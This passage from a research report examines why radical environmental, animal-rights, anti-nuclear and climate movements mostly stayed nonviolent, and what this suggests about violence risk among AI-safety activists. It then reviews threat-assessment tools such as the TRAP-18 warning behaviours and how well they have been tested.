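All three had a rule against harming people. Foreman wrote that monkeywrenching "is never directed against human beings or other forms of life," and the ELF called itself nonviolent because its fires had never hurt anyone. The rule also appears in Edward Abbey's *The Monkey Wrench Gang* (1975), the novel that inspired many of the saboteurs, in which a doctor repeatedly scolds a hot-headed comrade for reaching for his gun.

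Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012), in *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, tested how well the rule held. They combined 12 sources into a list of 1,069 crimes in the United States from 1970 to 2007. About 17 percent met their definition of terrorism, which included serious damage to property. The crimes peaked at 159 in 2001. Recorded damage exceeded $194 million, although most reports gave no amount.

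Only ten of the crimes injured anyone, and only one was fatal. In February 1990, someone shot and killed Hyram Kitchen, the dean of a veterinary school in Tennessee, a month after threats to kill one veterinary dean every month. Nobody claimed the murder, and federal investigators did not conclude that animal-rights activists were responsible. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming 2024) cites three assassinations by animal-rights activists from the same data, but the data include only one death, so the other two were presumably attempts.

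A larger count gives a similar result. Fleming reports that Michael Loadenthal examined 11,562 illegal acts linked to these movements between 1973 and 2010 and found four fatal attacks. Kaczynski committed three of them. In the fourth, an animal-rights activist murdered the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn in 2002. The activist said he wanted to protect Muslims.

This record surprised many experts. *Religion violence and radical environmentalism* (Taylor, 1998) quotes a terrorism scholar who had predicted that ecoterrorism would be "a major threat before the turn of the century." In 2005 an FBI official still ranked the ALF and ELF among the most serious domestic terrorism threats. The forecasters correctly predicted more attacks, but they also expected, or at least feared, that arsonists would go on to kill.

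### Was it the rule, or luck?

Luck helped keep deaths from radical environmental and animal rights attacks low. START's *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (2013), from a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, counts 239 arsons and bombings by the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and Animal Liberation Front (ALF) between 1995 and 2010. An arsonist who checks that a building is empty can still miss a guard, and the fire endangers firefighters. In 1987, a saw at a California mill hit a metal spike hidden in a log and broke, nearly decapitating a worker named George Alexander. Judi Bari, who later became a leader of Earth First!, publicly renounced tree-spiking and worked with loggers against it. Even so, most of the tree-spiking in Carson and colleagues' data came after Alexander's injury.

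But luck can't explain why the saboteurs so rarely tried to hurt anyone. The ALF and ELF had no leaders who could expel a member, and anyone could join by committing a crime in their name, so a violent person could have used the label at any time. Taylor thinks the movement's reverence for life discouraged killing.

That can't be the whole explanation, because opponents of abortion also call life sacred. The difference may lie in whom each movement blamed. Environmentalists mostly blamed companies and an economic system, and only 5 percent of their crimes in the data targeted people. Animal-rights activists could name the researcher who had cut open a particular monkey, and 26 percent of their crimes targeted people. Opponents of abortion accused individual doctors of murdering children, and some of them shot the doctors. Three movements are too few to prove a pattern, but they are consistent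 with the worry that calling AI executives murderers is more likely to lead to violence than calling AI dangerous.

The rule was also under growing strain. In 1997 fewer than one in ten of the crimes targeted people, but by 2005 almost half did. Most of these were threats and vandalism of people's homes and cars. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against an animal-testing company, sent death threats to the company's business partners. One financial backer sold its shares after a series of protests, and many activists counted this as a victory. Courts convicted six prominent members of the American campaign in 2006.

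By 2007 the total number of crimes had fallen 79 percent from its peak. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* attributes the decline to the crackdown on domestic terrorism after September 11, 2001, especially an FBI investigation from 2004 to 2008. Carson (2010), in *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, found that offenders responded to tougher laws but not to high-profile terrorist attacks. Much of the decline came before the best-known law, the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006, so that law can't be the main reason.

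Carson and colleagues also interviewed 25 activists in one northeastern city. Most feared that an arrest would ruin their careers, thought violence would discredit the cause, or considered violence wrong. One said violence was "just inconsistent" with animal rights. A few, though, admired people who broke the law. The interviewees were mainly students who protested legally, so we can learn little from them about why arsonists stopped.

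### Kaczynski's war on technology

Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, lived alone in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He had no movement behind him, so nobody could restrain him. In 1995 he threatened more killings unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future." As *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts, the FBI recommended printing it in the hope that someone would recognize the author. His relatives did, and contacted the police.

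In the manifesto, Kaczynski argues that people need to pursue goals that take real effort, and to reach some of them. He calls this the "power process." In his account, our ancestors met this need by finding food and shelter, but industry has made survival easy, so people turn to substitutes such as sports, research and activism, which leave them feeling empty. He says society also trains people to suppress anger and other natural impulses. He argues that technology forms one system that nobody controls, so reform is hopeless and revolutionaries have to destroy it.

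Conservative commentators called Kaczynski an environmentalist, partly in answer to liberals who had blamed the right for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Sean Fleming, a political theorist, examined that claim using journals from Kaczynski's cabin and decades of prison letters. He asked whether Kaczynski had taken his ideas from environmentalists and whether those ideas fit together as theirs do.

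Kaczynski had been bombing people for nearly a decade when he first heard of Earth First!, in about 1987. He took most of his ideas from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and from popular science rather than from environmentalism. The main exception was "wild nature," an ideal he sincerely held and had borrowed from an environmental historian. But environmentalists tend to see nature as a community of living things that depend on each other, whereas Kaczynski saw a violent struggle for survival in which killing was normal.

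Fleming suggests the useful test of asking what would change someone's mind. A radical environmentalist might welcome technology that stopped climate change. Kaczynski admitted that rational planning might one day solve environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the system because he thought a planned world would not be free.

Ted Kaczynski read radical environmentalists' publications and apparently used one to choose some of his targets. A magazine that names people as enemies can therefore help a killer who doesn't share its beliefs. He also tried to persuade Earth First! to fight technology instead of protecting wilderness. When that failed, he told his followers to work with environmentalists only for their own advantage.

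Kaczynski's defense lawyers said he was mentally ill, and a psychiatrist gave him a provisional diagnosis of schizophrenia. Prosecutors said he killed out of hatred. Fleming finds little evidence of delusions, and argues that psychology may explain why Kaczynski became violent but not why he attacked scientists and executives rather than his personal enemies. In a 1971 journal entry, Kaczynski called his motive "simply personal revenge" and wrote that he did not expect to accomplish anything, so the argument that violence doesn't work would not have dissuaded him at that time.

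### Kaczynski's successors

Individuals Tending to the Wild, known by its Spanish initials ITS, began sending bombs to scientists in Mexico in April 2011. Fleming, quoted by UnHerd, calls it the most prominent group that Kaczynski inspired. ITS and its offshoots have since claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece. HSToday reports that ITS also falsely took credit for several murders in the United States, where it doesn't seem to have any members.

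ITS at first sounded much like Kaczynski, but then decided that every citizen was part of the technological system, so nobody was innocent. It also admitted that it had no hope of winning. It praised the Islamic State and even Covid-19 for the damage they did to society. Lubrano notes that anarchists who oppose technology attack similar targets but usually avoid killing, whereas eco-extremists like ITS advocate indiscriminate violence.

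Kaczynski rejected ITS in 2012. He also rejected the eco-fascists, who adopted him as a hero although he thought racism distracted from the fight against technology. His objections made little difference to how others used his writing. The gunman who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted Kaczynski's manifesto, according to ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022).

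Eco-fascists also complicate the claim that environmentalists don't kill. Their choice of victims suggests that they are mainly racists, but Fleming warns against defending the claim by saying that no killer can be a true environmentalist. PauseAI and Stop AI could make the same mistake by claiming that anyone who turned violent had never belonged.

### What the cases share, and how AI activism differs

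Many of the killers had few ties to organized activists. Hill's church had expelled him, and Kaczynski never belonged to a movement. But the killers drew on ideas from other people, who could not control how those ideas were used. Hill started from the mainstream belief that abortion kills a child, and Kaczynski could not stop ITS from using his ideas for purposes he rejected. If the same is true of movements against AI, expelling violent members will do more to protect a group's reputation than to protect the public.

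Attacks on property did not reliably lead to murder. Seventeen years passed between the first arson at an abortion clinic and the first murder of an abortion doctor, and the ELF's campaign faded without a murder. But Kaczynski sabotaged property near his cabin before he began bombing people. Killings can also resume after a long gap, as they did when Tiller was murdered in 2009, almost 11 years after the previous murder of an abortion doctor. A few quiet years after the attack on Altman's home would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

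Like opponents of abortion, activists against AI can name the individuals they hold responsible, and some in both movements call those individuals murderers. But Hill believed that Britton would kill particular children that same morning, whereas extinction from AI is a future risk that no single person's work will clearly cause, which makes it harder to see an attack as a rescue. On the other hand, activists who fear extinction expect to die with their families, and fear for one's own family may be a stronger motive than concern for strangers.

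The anti-abortion movement also had centuries-old churches with settled teachings on killing and the authority to excommunicate Hill, though neither deterred him. PauseAI was founded in 2023. Its code of conduct forbids violence, but a member can leave the group far more easily than Hill could leave a church.

Stop AI defines violence much more broadly than the ELF, counting even a smashed window. This spares it the risk of killing someone by accident, but leaves members who give up on blockades with no accepted form of sabotage. Some environmentalists may have burned empty buildings instead of attacking people. Nobody has shown this, though, and clinic arsons did not prevent Shannon from shooting Tiller.

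Kaczynski differs most from activists who fear extinction, because even a safe AI would not have satisfied him. GNET also distinguishes people who want to destroy the whole industrial system from those who justify violence with their concerns about AI. Kaczynski and the man accused of attacking Altman's home had different goals, but both allegedly attacked individuals who worked in technology, and neither had a group around him that could have talked him out of it.

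## Why did the anti-nuclear and climate movements stay mostly nonviolent?

Many opponents of nuclear weapons and fossil fuels expected the end of civilization, much as activists against AI expect extinction. Millions of people joined those movements, and very few attacked anyone. One reason is that the large protest groups planned for restraint. They trained their members, argued with the impatient ones and kept talking to the other side. These efforts could only restrain members, though, and most of the violence came from people outside the groups.

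### Mass protest and training in nonviolence

On June 12, 1982, about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. Many of them believed that a single mistake could start a war that would kill them within hours. Yet their main proposal was a modest one, that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Voters in eight states approved a freeze that November.

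A related movement against nuclear power did much to develop nonviolence training. In the spring of 1977, the Clamshell Alliance, a network of New England groups, occupied the building site of a reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Everyone who took part first had to attend a training session, which Quakers helped run, where people took turns playing police and protesters. Protesters then joined "affinity groups" of roughly 10 to 20 people, who made decisions together and looked after each other through arrest and jail. Police arrested 1,414 people and held many of them in armories for up to two weeks.

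The alliance later split over whether to cut through the site's fences. The members who wanted to cut them tried their own occupation in 1979, and police drove them off. Even these militants had no plan to hurt the guards.

Some religious activists went further. In September 1980 eight of them, including the Catholic priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania and hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads. They called themselves the Plowshares Eight, after the biblical prophecy about beating swords into plowshares. Activists have since carried out about 100 similar actions, in which they damage a weapon and then wait for the police. Courts have sometimes imposed severe sentences, including 18 years for two people who damaged a missile silo in Missouri in 1984. Stop AI would count the hammering as violence, but no Plowshares action is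 known to have injured anyone.

### The exceptions

Direct Action was a cell of five Canadian anarchists who thought legal protest had failed. On October 14, 1982, they bombed a Toronto factory where Litton Industries made guidance systems for cruise missiles. They phoned in a warning, but the bomb exploded early and injured ten people. The group apologized for the injuries. Peace activists who had been holding sit-ins at the factory distanced themselves from the bombing. Courts sentenced the five members to terms ranging from six years to life.

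Norman Mayer acted alone when he threatened to blow up the Washington Monument on December 8, 1982. Mayer, who was 66 and had spent months picketing the White House, parked a van beside the monument and demanded a national debate on banning nuclear weapons. After ten hours he drove off in the van, which contained no explosives, and police shot him dead.

The deadliest attacks on the nuclear industry came from ETA, an armed organization whose main cause was Basque independence. It killed five people between 1978 and 1982 in its campaign against the Lemóniz nuclear plant in northern Spain. Local opponents of the plant had held huge peaceful marches. ETA had been killing people before it began to oppose nuclear power.

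### The climate movement's path

In 2007 the British writer John Lanchester wondered why climate activists had not turned to terrorism, given what they believed was at stake. People now ask the same about activists against AI.

Extinction Rebellion, founded in Britain in 2018, relied on mass civil disobedience, drawing on the same research by Chenoweth that later inspired Stop AI. Over 11 days in April 2019, its members blocked roads and bridges in London, and police arrested more than 1,000 people. The group wanted Britain to cut its net emissions to zero by 2025, just six years later.

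Two smaller groups began blocking roads in 2022 and accepted more risk. Just Stop Oil wanted Britain to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Members of Last Generation glued themselves to roads in Germany. The group took its name from the idea that people alive now are the last who can prevent a climate collapse.

Britain and Germany both cracked down on climate protesters. Parliament created a new public nuisance offense in Britain that carries up to ten years in prison. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years for using a video call to help plan a motorway blockade. An appeals court later cut the sentence to four years. In Germany, police searched the homes of Last Generation members in 2023 because prosecutors suspected the group of being a criminal organization.

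None of the three groups responded with violence. Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would rely less on disruption. Last Generation's members stopped gluing themselves to roads in 2024, and the group later changed its name. Just Stop Oil ended its protests in 2025, saying that its demand for no new oil and gas licenses had become government policy.

The best-known argument for going beyond peaceful protest is *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) by Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology. Malm thinks climate activists have learned a false history in which peaceful protest alone won women the vote and ended apartheid. Suffragettes smashed windows and set fires, and Malm argues that their militancy helped. He wants activists to sabotage new fossil-fuel equipment and luxuries such as SUVs, but never to harm people. Critics reply that sabotage would drive away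 supporters and invite repression.

Few climate activists have taken the title of Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* literally. Some have let the air out of SUV tires. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who belonged to a Catholic community in Iowa, damaged an American oil pipeline and its construction equipment in 2016 and 2017, before Malm's book appeared. They hurt nobody and confessed in public, much as Plowshares activists do. A judge applied a terrorism provision and sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison.

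### Attacks on Germany's power supply

The main challenge to the movement's peaceful record comes from Germany, where saboteurs have signed letters as Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") since 2011. Outsiders can't tell whether they are one group or several. In March 2024 they cut the power to Tesla's factory near Berlin. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that they called Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, a "techno-fascist."

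The attack on Berlin's power cables in January 2026, which Lubrano also attributes to Vulkangruppe, did far more harm. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports that about 100,000 people spent days without electricity or heating in freezing weather, in the city's longest blackout since the Second World War. The attackers said their target was the fossil-fuel industry. They attacked only cables, but cutting off heating in January endangers old or ill people. By July, police had reportedly identified suspects.

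Investigators have also named four far-left suspects, aged 28 to 36, in a September 2025 arson attack that cut power to about 50,000 homes and businesses around a Berlin technology park. A year later they had not finished the investigation, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

A more recent case seems closer to the climate movement. On September 8, 2026, police arrested a 48-year-old man over a series of attacks on the German grid near coal-fired power plants. Officials had at first feared that a foreign state was behind them. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reported that investigators then found letters justifying the attacks as part of the fight against fossil fuels, and that the interior minister said a single activist was probably responsible. Federal prosecutors took over the case two days after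 the arrest, according to dpa's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026). It has apparently not reached trial.

In October a fire in the Marzahn district caused another blackout in Berlin. According to *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026), a previously unknown group called Kinder des Zorns ("Children of Wrath") claimed responsibility for the fire in a letter criticizing capitalism.

It is hard to say how many of these attackers ever belonged to the climate movement. Felix Neumann, an extremism researcher, told the Walsroder Zeitung (*Sabotage im Namen des Klimaschutzes*, 2026) that the September suspect was unusual because police had identified and arrested him, which they had not done with Vulkangruppe. Without trials, nobody can check whether the saboteurs once sat on roads with Last Generation and lost patience. That seems unlikely for Vulkangruppe, since people were using the name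 a decade before Last Generation existed. It is more plausible for the man arrested in September, whose letters reportedly complained that politicians were doing nothing about the suffering caused by coal.

### Five kinds of internal brake

Most groups commit less violence than they could. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018) describes five types of brakes, which are the norms, arguments and practices that members use to hold each other back. The paper covers jihadists, the British extreme right of the 1990s and Britain's animal liberation movement.

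| Kind of brake | What holds people back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The belief that more violence would fail, or would cost the group allies and supporters | Veterans of Algeria's civil war warned other jihadists that excessive violence loses public support |
| Moral | Norms about when violence is allowed and whom nobody may attack | Al-Qaeda's leaders issued rules on whom their followers could not target |
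| Group identity | Members' idea of themselves as people who don't do such things | An Animal Liberation Front support group refused to fund activists on trial for setting fire to a pub |
| View of opponents | Refusal to treat everyone on the other side as the same, or as beyond persuasion | Some far-right activists felt guilty after attacking left-wing newspaper sellers |
| Organization | Training, limited goals, and places where moderates can argue with radicals | Moderates criticized violent tactics in a magazine that militants had founded |

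Both peaceful movements had strong strategic reasons to avoid violence. The nuclear freeze campaign needed votes and Extinction Rebellion needed crowds, so organizers could tell impatient members that a bomb would ruin the campaign. PauseAI has a similar reason for restraint, because it wants legislators to keep answering its calls. Stop AI, which had about 20 active members in late 2025 and few allies, has less to lose. Strategic reasons also stop restraining someone who decides that peaceful protest isn't working, as Kirchner reportedly did.

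A moral rule against violence can survive that disappointment. Many anti-nuclear organizers were Quakers or Catholics who thought killing was wrong even if it would prevent a war. The climate movement was more secular and defended nonviolence mainly by arguing that it works. Malm could challenge that argument with historical counterexamples, but these would not have persuaded someone who opposed killing on principle. PauseAI and Stop AI also forbid violence, but they have no such religious tradition behind the rule. Busher and colleagues also warn that people easily reinterpret moral rules. Some animal liberationists justified intimidation by claiming a higher duty to prevent imminent deaths, and a member who believes Stop AI's talk of attempted murder could reason the same way.

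People who see themselves as nonviolent may never consider an attack. In both older movements, activists could earn respect by getting arrested, without hurting anyone, and Kaufmyn's week in jail probably earned respect in Stop AI in the same way. Penalties also matter. After the support group withheld its money over the pub fire, animal liberationists carried out no similar attacks. Hall allegedly imposed a similar penalty by refusing Kirchner access to Stop AI's funds, but Kirchner left within the week. A group can also quickly stop seeing itself as nonviolent. Busher and colleagues cite research that treats the 1993 murder of David Gunn as the moment when the anti-abortion movement's peaceful habits broke down and other attacks on doctors followed.

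The anti-nuclear and climate movements differed most clearly from Stop AI in how activists saw their opponents. Peace activists in Toronto handed leaflets to Litton's workers and wanted the factory to make civilian products. Extinction Rebellion's founding principles told members to avoid blaming and shaming, because no individual was at fault for the whole system. Under Kirchner and Reichstadter, Stop AI accused named people of murder. PauseAI is closer to Extinction Rebellion. It bans attacks on people's character, which is a sensible way to keep members from deciding that AI executives can't be persuaded.

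Organization helped keep protesters nonviolent. A frightened or furious protester at Seabrook was surrounded by people who had practiced staying calm together. Extinction Rebellion also trained its members, though its loose structure made rules harder to enforce. PauseAI has a code of conduct, smaller goals to work on, such as regulation, and a forum where members can argue. Stop AI had a pledge but few people to spare for training.

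All five kinds of brake have the same limitation, which follows from Busher and colleagues' definition. A brake is internal to the extent that the person being held back sees the others as part of the same group. Mayer, who acted alone, saw nobody in the peace movement that way, and ETA was not accountable to the marchers at Lemóniz. Moreno-Gama seldom posted on PauseAI's forum, so he may not have cared what its members thought of him.

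The typology is also only descriptive, and nobody has measured how well each brake works. The jihadists had several kinds of brakes, but al-Qaeda's leaders still failed to restrain their commander in Iraq. Busher and colleagues advise against using the typology as a checklist, because a group that constantly argues against violence may have members who want it. Stop AI's ban on jokes about violence could have reflected strong discipline or worry about particular members.

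### Repression, politics, recruits and deadlines

The record doesn't fit well with the idea that these movements stayed peaceful because they escaped the kind of repression that drives people underground, rather than because of internal restraints. Plowshares activists stayed nonviolent through sentences of up to 18 years, and Just Stop Oil disbanded after its members received some of the longest sentences that British courts had ever given for peaceful protest.

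Repression can still make violence more likely. CREST, the British research center that funded the typology, notes that outside measures, such as jailing the organizers who run the training, sometimes undermine a group's own brakes on violence. Lubrano warns that treating lawful critics of technology as a security threat would make the most radical factions seem right. The German sabotage doesn't show whether repression has this effect, because Vulkangruppe was active long before the raids on Last Generation, and it isn't publicly known whether the raids affected the man arrested in September.

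Another explanation is that governments made concessions. Voters endorsed the freeze, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles. Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal target within months of Extinction Rebellion's first big blockade. Abrams applies this idea to AI, arguing that violence can seem like the only answer when a government stops responding to its citizens. She thinks the slowness of democracy adds to the urgency felt by people who fear extinction, and that proposals in 14 states to pause data center construction could relieve some of the pressure.

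She is probably right about most people, who have little reason to break the law while they are winning votes. But political success didn't stop everyone. Mayer made his threat five weeks after the freeze won in eight states. When Vulkangruppe attacked Tesla, Germany had already passed a law to close its coal plants, and the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, were in government. Someone who rejects the whole system, or who is desperate for other reasons, may not notice that the moderates are winning.

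These movements may have stayed mostly nonviolent partly because they attracted gentle people. They drew on churches, universities and the middle class, and many members had careers to lose. But educated idealists can also turn to violence. Ulrike Meinhof campaigned against nuclear weapons as a student in the 1950s, and in 1970 she helped found the Red Army Faction, a far-left West German group that murdered more than 30 people. By then she had taken up other causes and moved among people who approved of violence. A movement's rules also affect who joins. Someone hoping for a fight would not have enjoyed the role-playing at Seabrook, so good organization may explain some of the members' apparent gentleness.

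A short deadline, like the one Stop AI gave, doesn't make violence inevitable. The anti-nuclear and climate movements stayed mostly nonviolent, even though nuclear war could have come at any time and Last Generation's members thought they had only a few years.

The consequences of missing a deadline may matter more. Britain missed Extinction Rebellion's 2025 target, but preventing any fraction of a degree of warming still saves lives, so activists had something left to work for. Opponents of nuclear weapons could count each year without a nuclear war as a success. Activists who fear superintelligence think there will be no chance to recover from the first failure, which leaves them less room for partial victories. If they come to believe that a company is weeks away from building superintelligence, a situation with no close precedent in the anti-nuclear or climate movements, they could be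 much more tempted by last-resort thinking than climate activists were.

### The danger of studying only violent movements

Researchers know much more about why groups become violent than about why they don't. Busher and Macklin, in *The Application, Functioning and Failure of the 'Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation'*, say that research on why groups refrain from violence has lagged behind for some time. Journalists also pay more attention to violence, because a bombing is more newsworthy than a nonviolence training session.

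Studying only violent movements can make a belief look more dangerous than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 movements believe everything is at stake and 10 of them produce a killer, while another 100 have ordinary aims and 5 of them do. Someone who studies only the 15 violent movements will find that two-thirds believed everything was at stake, and may conclude that such beliefs usually lead to murder. Yet 90 percent of the movements with those beliefs killed nobody. Comparing all 200 would show that the beliefs doubled a fairly low risk, from 5 to 10 percent.

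Comparing AI activists only with Paul Hill and Theodore Kaczynski is a mistake because it selects cases for their violence. Choosing the anti-nuclear and climate movements because they were peaceful would be the same mistake. A fair test would require deciding in advance which beliefs qualify, listing every movement that held them, and only then looking for violence. Nobody seems to have done this. The test would also need a rule for who belongs to a movement, because the anti-nuclear movement's death toll rises by five if ETA counts as part of it.

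Size also matters, because a movement of millions can produce a few bombers and still have a very low rate of violence. If PauseAI and Stop AI have about 5,000 supporters between them, counting both Kirchner and Moreno-Gama would give a rate of 400 per million, equivalent to 400 people in the Central Park crowd. But neither man clearly belongs in that count. One alleged attacker is a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of people who have heard that AI might kill everyone.

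## Which warning signs are useful, and how reliable are they?

Most people who attack alone show some sign of it beforehand, usually to somebody they know. Many people who never hurt anyone show the same signs. The signs can help someone decide whether a worry about a friend is serious, but nobody has shown that they can be used to identify a future attacker among activists.

### Eight warning behaviors

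The best-known list comes from the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy, who thinks that what people have started to do is a better guide than their diagnosis or background. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) described eight "warning behaviors," with examples from assassinations, mass murders, stalking and terrorism. Each is a pattern that may mean the risk is rising:

- **Pathway:** researching, planning or preparing an attack, or starting to carry it out.
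- **Fixation:** an increasingly unhealthy preoccupation with a person or a cause, while the person's work and relationships deteriorate.
- **Identification:** wanting to be a warrior, admiring earlier attackers as models, or seeing oneself as the agent of a cause. A close attachment to weapons or military gear also counts.
- **Novel aggression:** a first act of violence that seems unrelated to any planned attack. The person may be testing whether they can do it.
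- **Energy burst:** more frequent or more varied activity related to the target, often harmless in itself, in the hours, days or weeks before an attack.
- **Leakage:** telling a third party, directly or by hints, of an intent to do harm.
- **Last resort:** words or acts showing that someone thinks they have to use violence, and soon. A loss in love or work often sets it off, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services.
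- **Directly communicated threat:** a threat to the target or the police before an attack.

Research on lone actors has not found direct threats to be an important warning sign. In one comparison, attackers were less likely to have made one than people who had merely worried the authorities. This makes sense because someone planning an attack has good reason not to warn the target. AI companies still have to take threats seriously, but a person who hasn't made one may still be dangerous.

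### Who knew beforehand?

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism alone or nearly alone. It found no common profile. Attacks were rarely sudden, and many of the 119 had been in regular contact with a wider movement or pressure group.

In 82 percent of cases, other people knew about the person's grievance, and in 79 percent they knew about the person's extremist views. Family or friends knew that the person intended violence in 64 percent of cases, and in 58 percent somebody knew details of the preparations.

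Mass shooters leak their intentions at least as often. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) found that 85.7 percent had communicated violent thoughts or intentions, mostly in person and often to friends, relatives or coworkers. They planned for about ten months on average, so the people they told often had time to respond.

People planning violence may reveal different things to different audiences. Thirty-one Americans convicted over lone-actor plots inspired by the Islamic State mostly expressed support for violence in writing, online and in public. They more often revealed their intentions and plans in speech, to people they took for fellow sympathizers. If the same is true of activists against AI, forum moderators will mostly see support for violence, while friends are more likely to hear about a plan.

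These percentages don't measure how likely someone who shows a warning sign is to attack. For example, 64 percent of lone actors told someone close to them, but that doesn't mean 64 percent of people who say such things will attack. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) asked ordinary people in Britain, the United States and Western Europe about the same signs. Of the 706 who answered the more sensitive questions directly, 12.8 percent said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. In the full sample of 2,108, 7.8 percent said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. The participants came from a paid online panel, so the figures may not fit the whole population, but violent talk is clearly far more common than terrorism.

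### The TRAP-18

Meloy combined the eight warning behaviors with ten longer-term traits in the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. Five of the traits concern the person's life: a career setback, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, rejection by a group the person wanted to join, a major mental disorder, and a history of planned criminal violence. Three concern the cause: a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies an attack, and dependence on an online community. The last two are unusual tactical creativity and a change in thinking and emotion.

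That change is the most useful of the ten for a friend to know about. Guldimann and Meloy (2020) write in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* that "argument ceases, and preaching begins." The person becomes more absolute, loses their sense of humor, and moves from anger to contempt and then disgust. The surveys by Tausch and colleagues also pointed to contempt.

A trained assessor marks each of the 18 items as present or absent, then makes a judgment. No cutoff score classifies a person as dangerous. Guldimann and Meloy compare the result to a weather forecast. If someone has several of the traits but no warning behavior, the assessor issues a "watch" and reviews the case regularly. A single warning behavior is enough for a "warning," which means actively managing the case, for example by interviewing the person and their family. Guldimann and Meloy add that a grievance, an ideology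 and a change in thinking may together justify the same response even without a warning behavior.

Taken literally, the single-behavior rule would flag far too many activists. Identification includes seeing oneself as the agent of a cause. That describes almost anyone who goes to jail for a cause, and it would fit Kaufmyn. A trained assessor would presumably look for more than that, and Guldimann and Meloy warn against using their short definitions without training. But an anxious colleague or a security guard with a printed list could easily flag most members of Stop AI.

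### How well has anyone tested it?

Researchers have tested the TRAP-18 far more than any other tool for assessing the risk of violent extremism. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 13 studies of it through 2021, three of which covered only one person each. The table shows results from six of the larger studies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the number of items present perfectly separated violent people from the rest.

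| People studied | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 attackers in Europe | None | 13 of the 18 items each appeared in most of them |
| 111 lone actors in the United States and Europe | 67 completed attacks, 44 thwarted | 70 percent had at least half the items |
| 58 American "sovereign citizens," who reject the government's authority | 30 violent offenders, 28 nonviolent | Correlation of 0.65 |
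| 80 Islamist extremists | Violent and nonviolent | Correlation of 0.64 |
| 44 homeless people with severe mental illness | 2 violent, 42 not | Both violent people scored above everyone else |
| 56 North Americans | 33 attackers, 23 people who had worried the authorities | Correlation of 0.21, which could be chance |

The 111 lone actors included 30 with a single cause, mostly opposition to abortion. These 30 showed about as many of the warning signs on the list as the Islamist and far-right actors did, so the list may also work for AI activists, though nobody has tried it on them.

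Pooling the four studies that compared violent people with others gives a correlation of 0.62. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found this suspiciously high, because well-established tools for predicting ordinary violence or sexual reoffending reach only about 0.4 to 0.5. They also pointed out that none of the studies scored people first and then waited to see what they did. The researchers already knew who had attacked, and someone who reads about a known bomber's life may see warning signs in ordinary details.

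Most of the studies also relied on news reports and other public sources. In a study of 77 people, researchers couldn't score about half the items for the average subject. The perfect result among homeless patients depended on just two people. Meloy is an author of most of the studies and may earn royalties from the instrument, and developers tend to report better results for their own tools than outsiders do. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues want independent tests, though they don't accuse anyone of misconduct.

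Counting the items sorted 76 percent of the sovereign citizens correctly, which is fairly good but less impressive than it sounds, because calling all of them violent would have been right 52 percent of the time.

The 56 North Americans are the most relevant sample, because an assessor has to tell attackers apart from other worrying people, not from the general public. That study also had the weakest correlation. Some items may be more useful than the total, though. The attackers in that sample more often showed pathway, identification, energy burst and last-resort behavior. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, names these as the four that best separate attackers from others across several studies. Leakage and fixation did not separate the attackers from the others among the 56, perhaps because these behaviors are what bring people to the authorities'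 attention.

The comparison is unavoidably flawed because the authorities had intervened with the 23 people who did not attack, and some of them might have attacked otherwise. Meloy (2012) calls this the paradox of threat assessment, because nobody can know which people an intervention stopped. If the interventions worked, some of the 23 were dangerous, and the instrument would look less accurate than it is.

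It is also unclear how well the TRAP-18 works outside research. Two researchers who use it to score the same case usually agree. But with a different instrument, the ERG22+, agreement was 0.93 among researchers (1 is perfect) and only 0.47 and 0.59 among trained practitioners on two cases. None of the 13 studies tested whether practitioners who use the TRAP-18 in their daily work agree more closely than that.

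### Scoring Kirchner and Moreno-Gama

Scoring Kirchner and Moreno-Gama from public reports has all the weaknesses of those studies, and neither man has given a full account of his own. The scores can still show which signs other people could have seen in time. In the table, "visible" means someone could have noticed the sign before Kirchner disappeared or before the attack on Altman's home, and "hindsight" means the sign apparently became known only afterwards.

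| Warning behavior | Kirchner | Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Unclear: he allegedly demanded money, but nobody knows what for | Hindsight: alleged planning, a list of targets and an armed journey from Texas |
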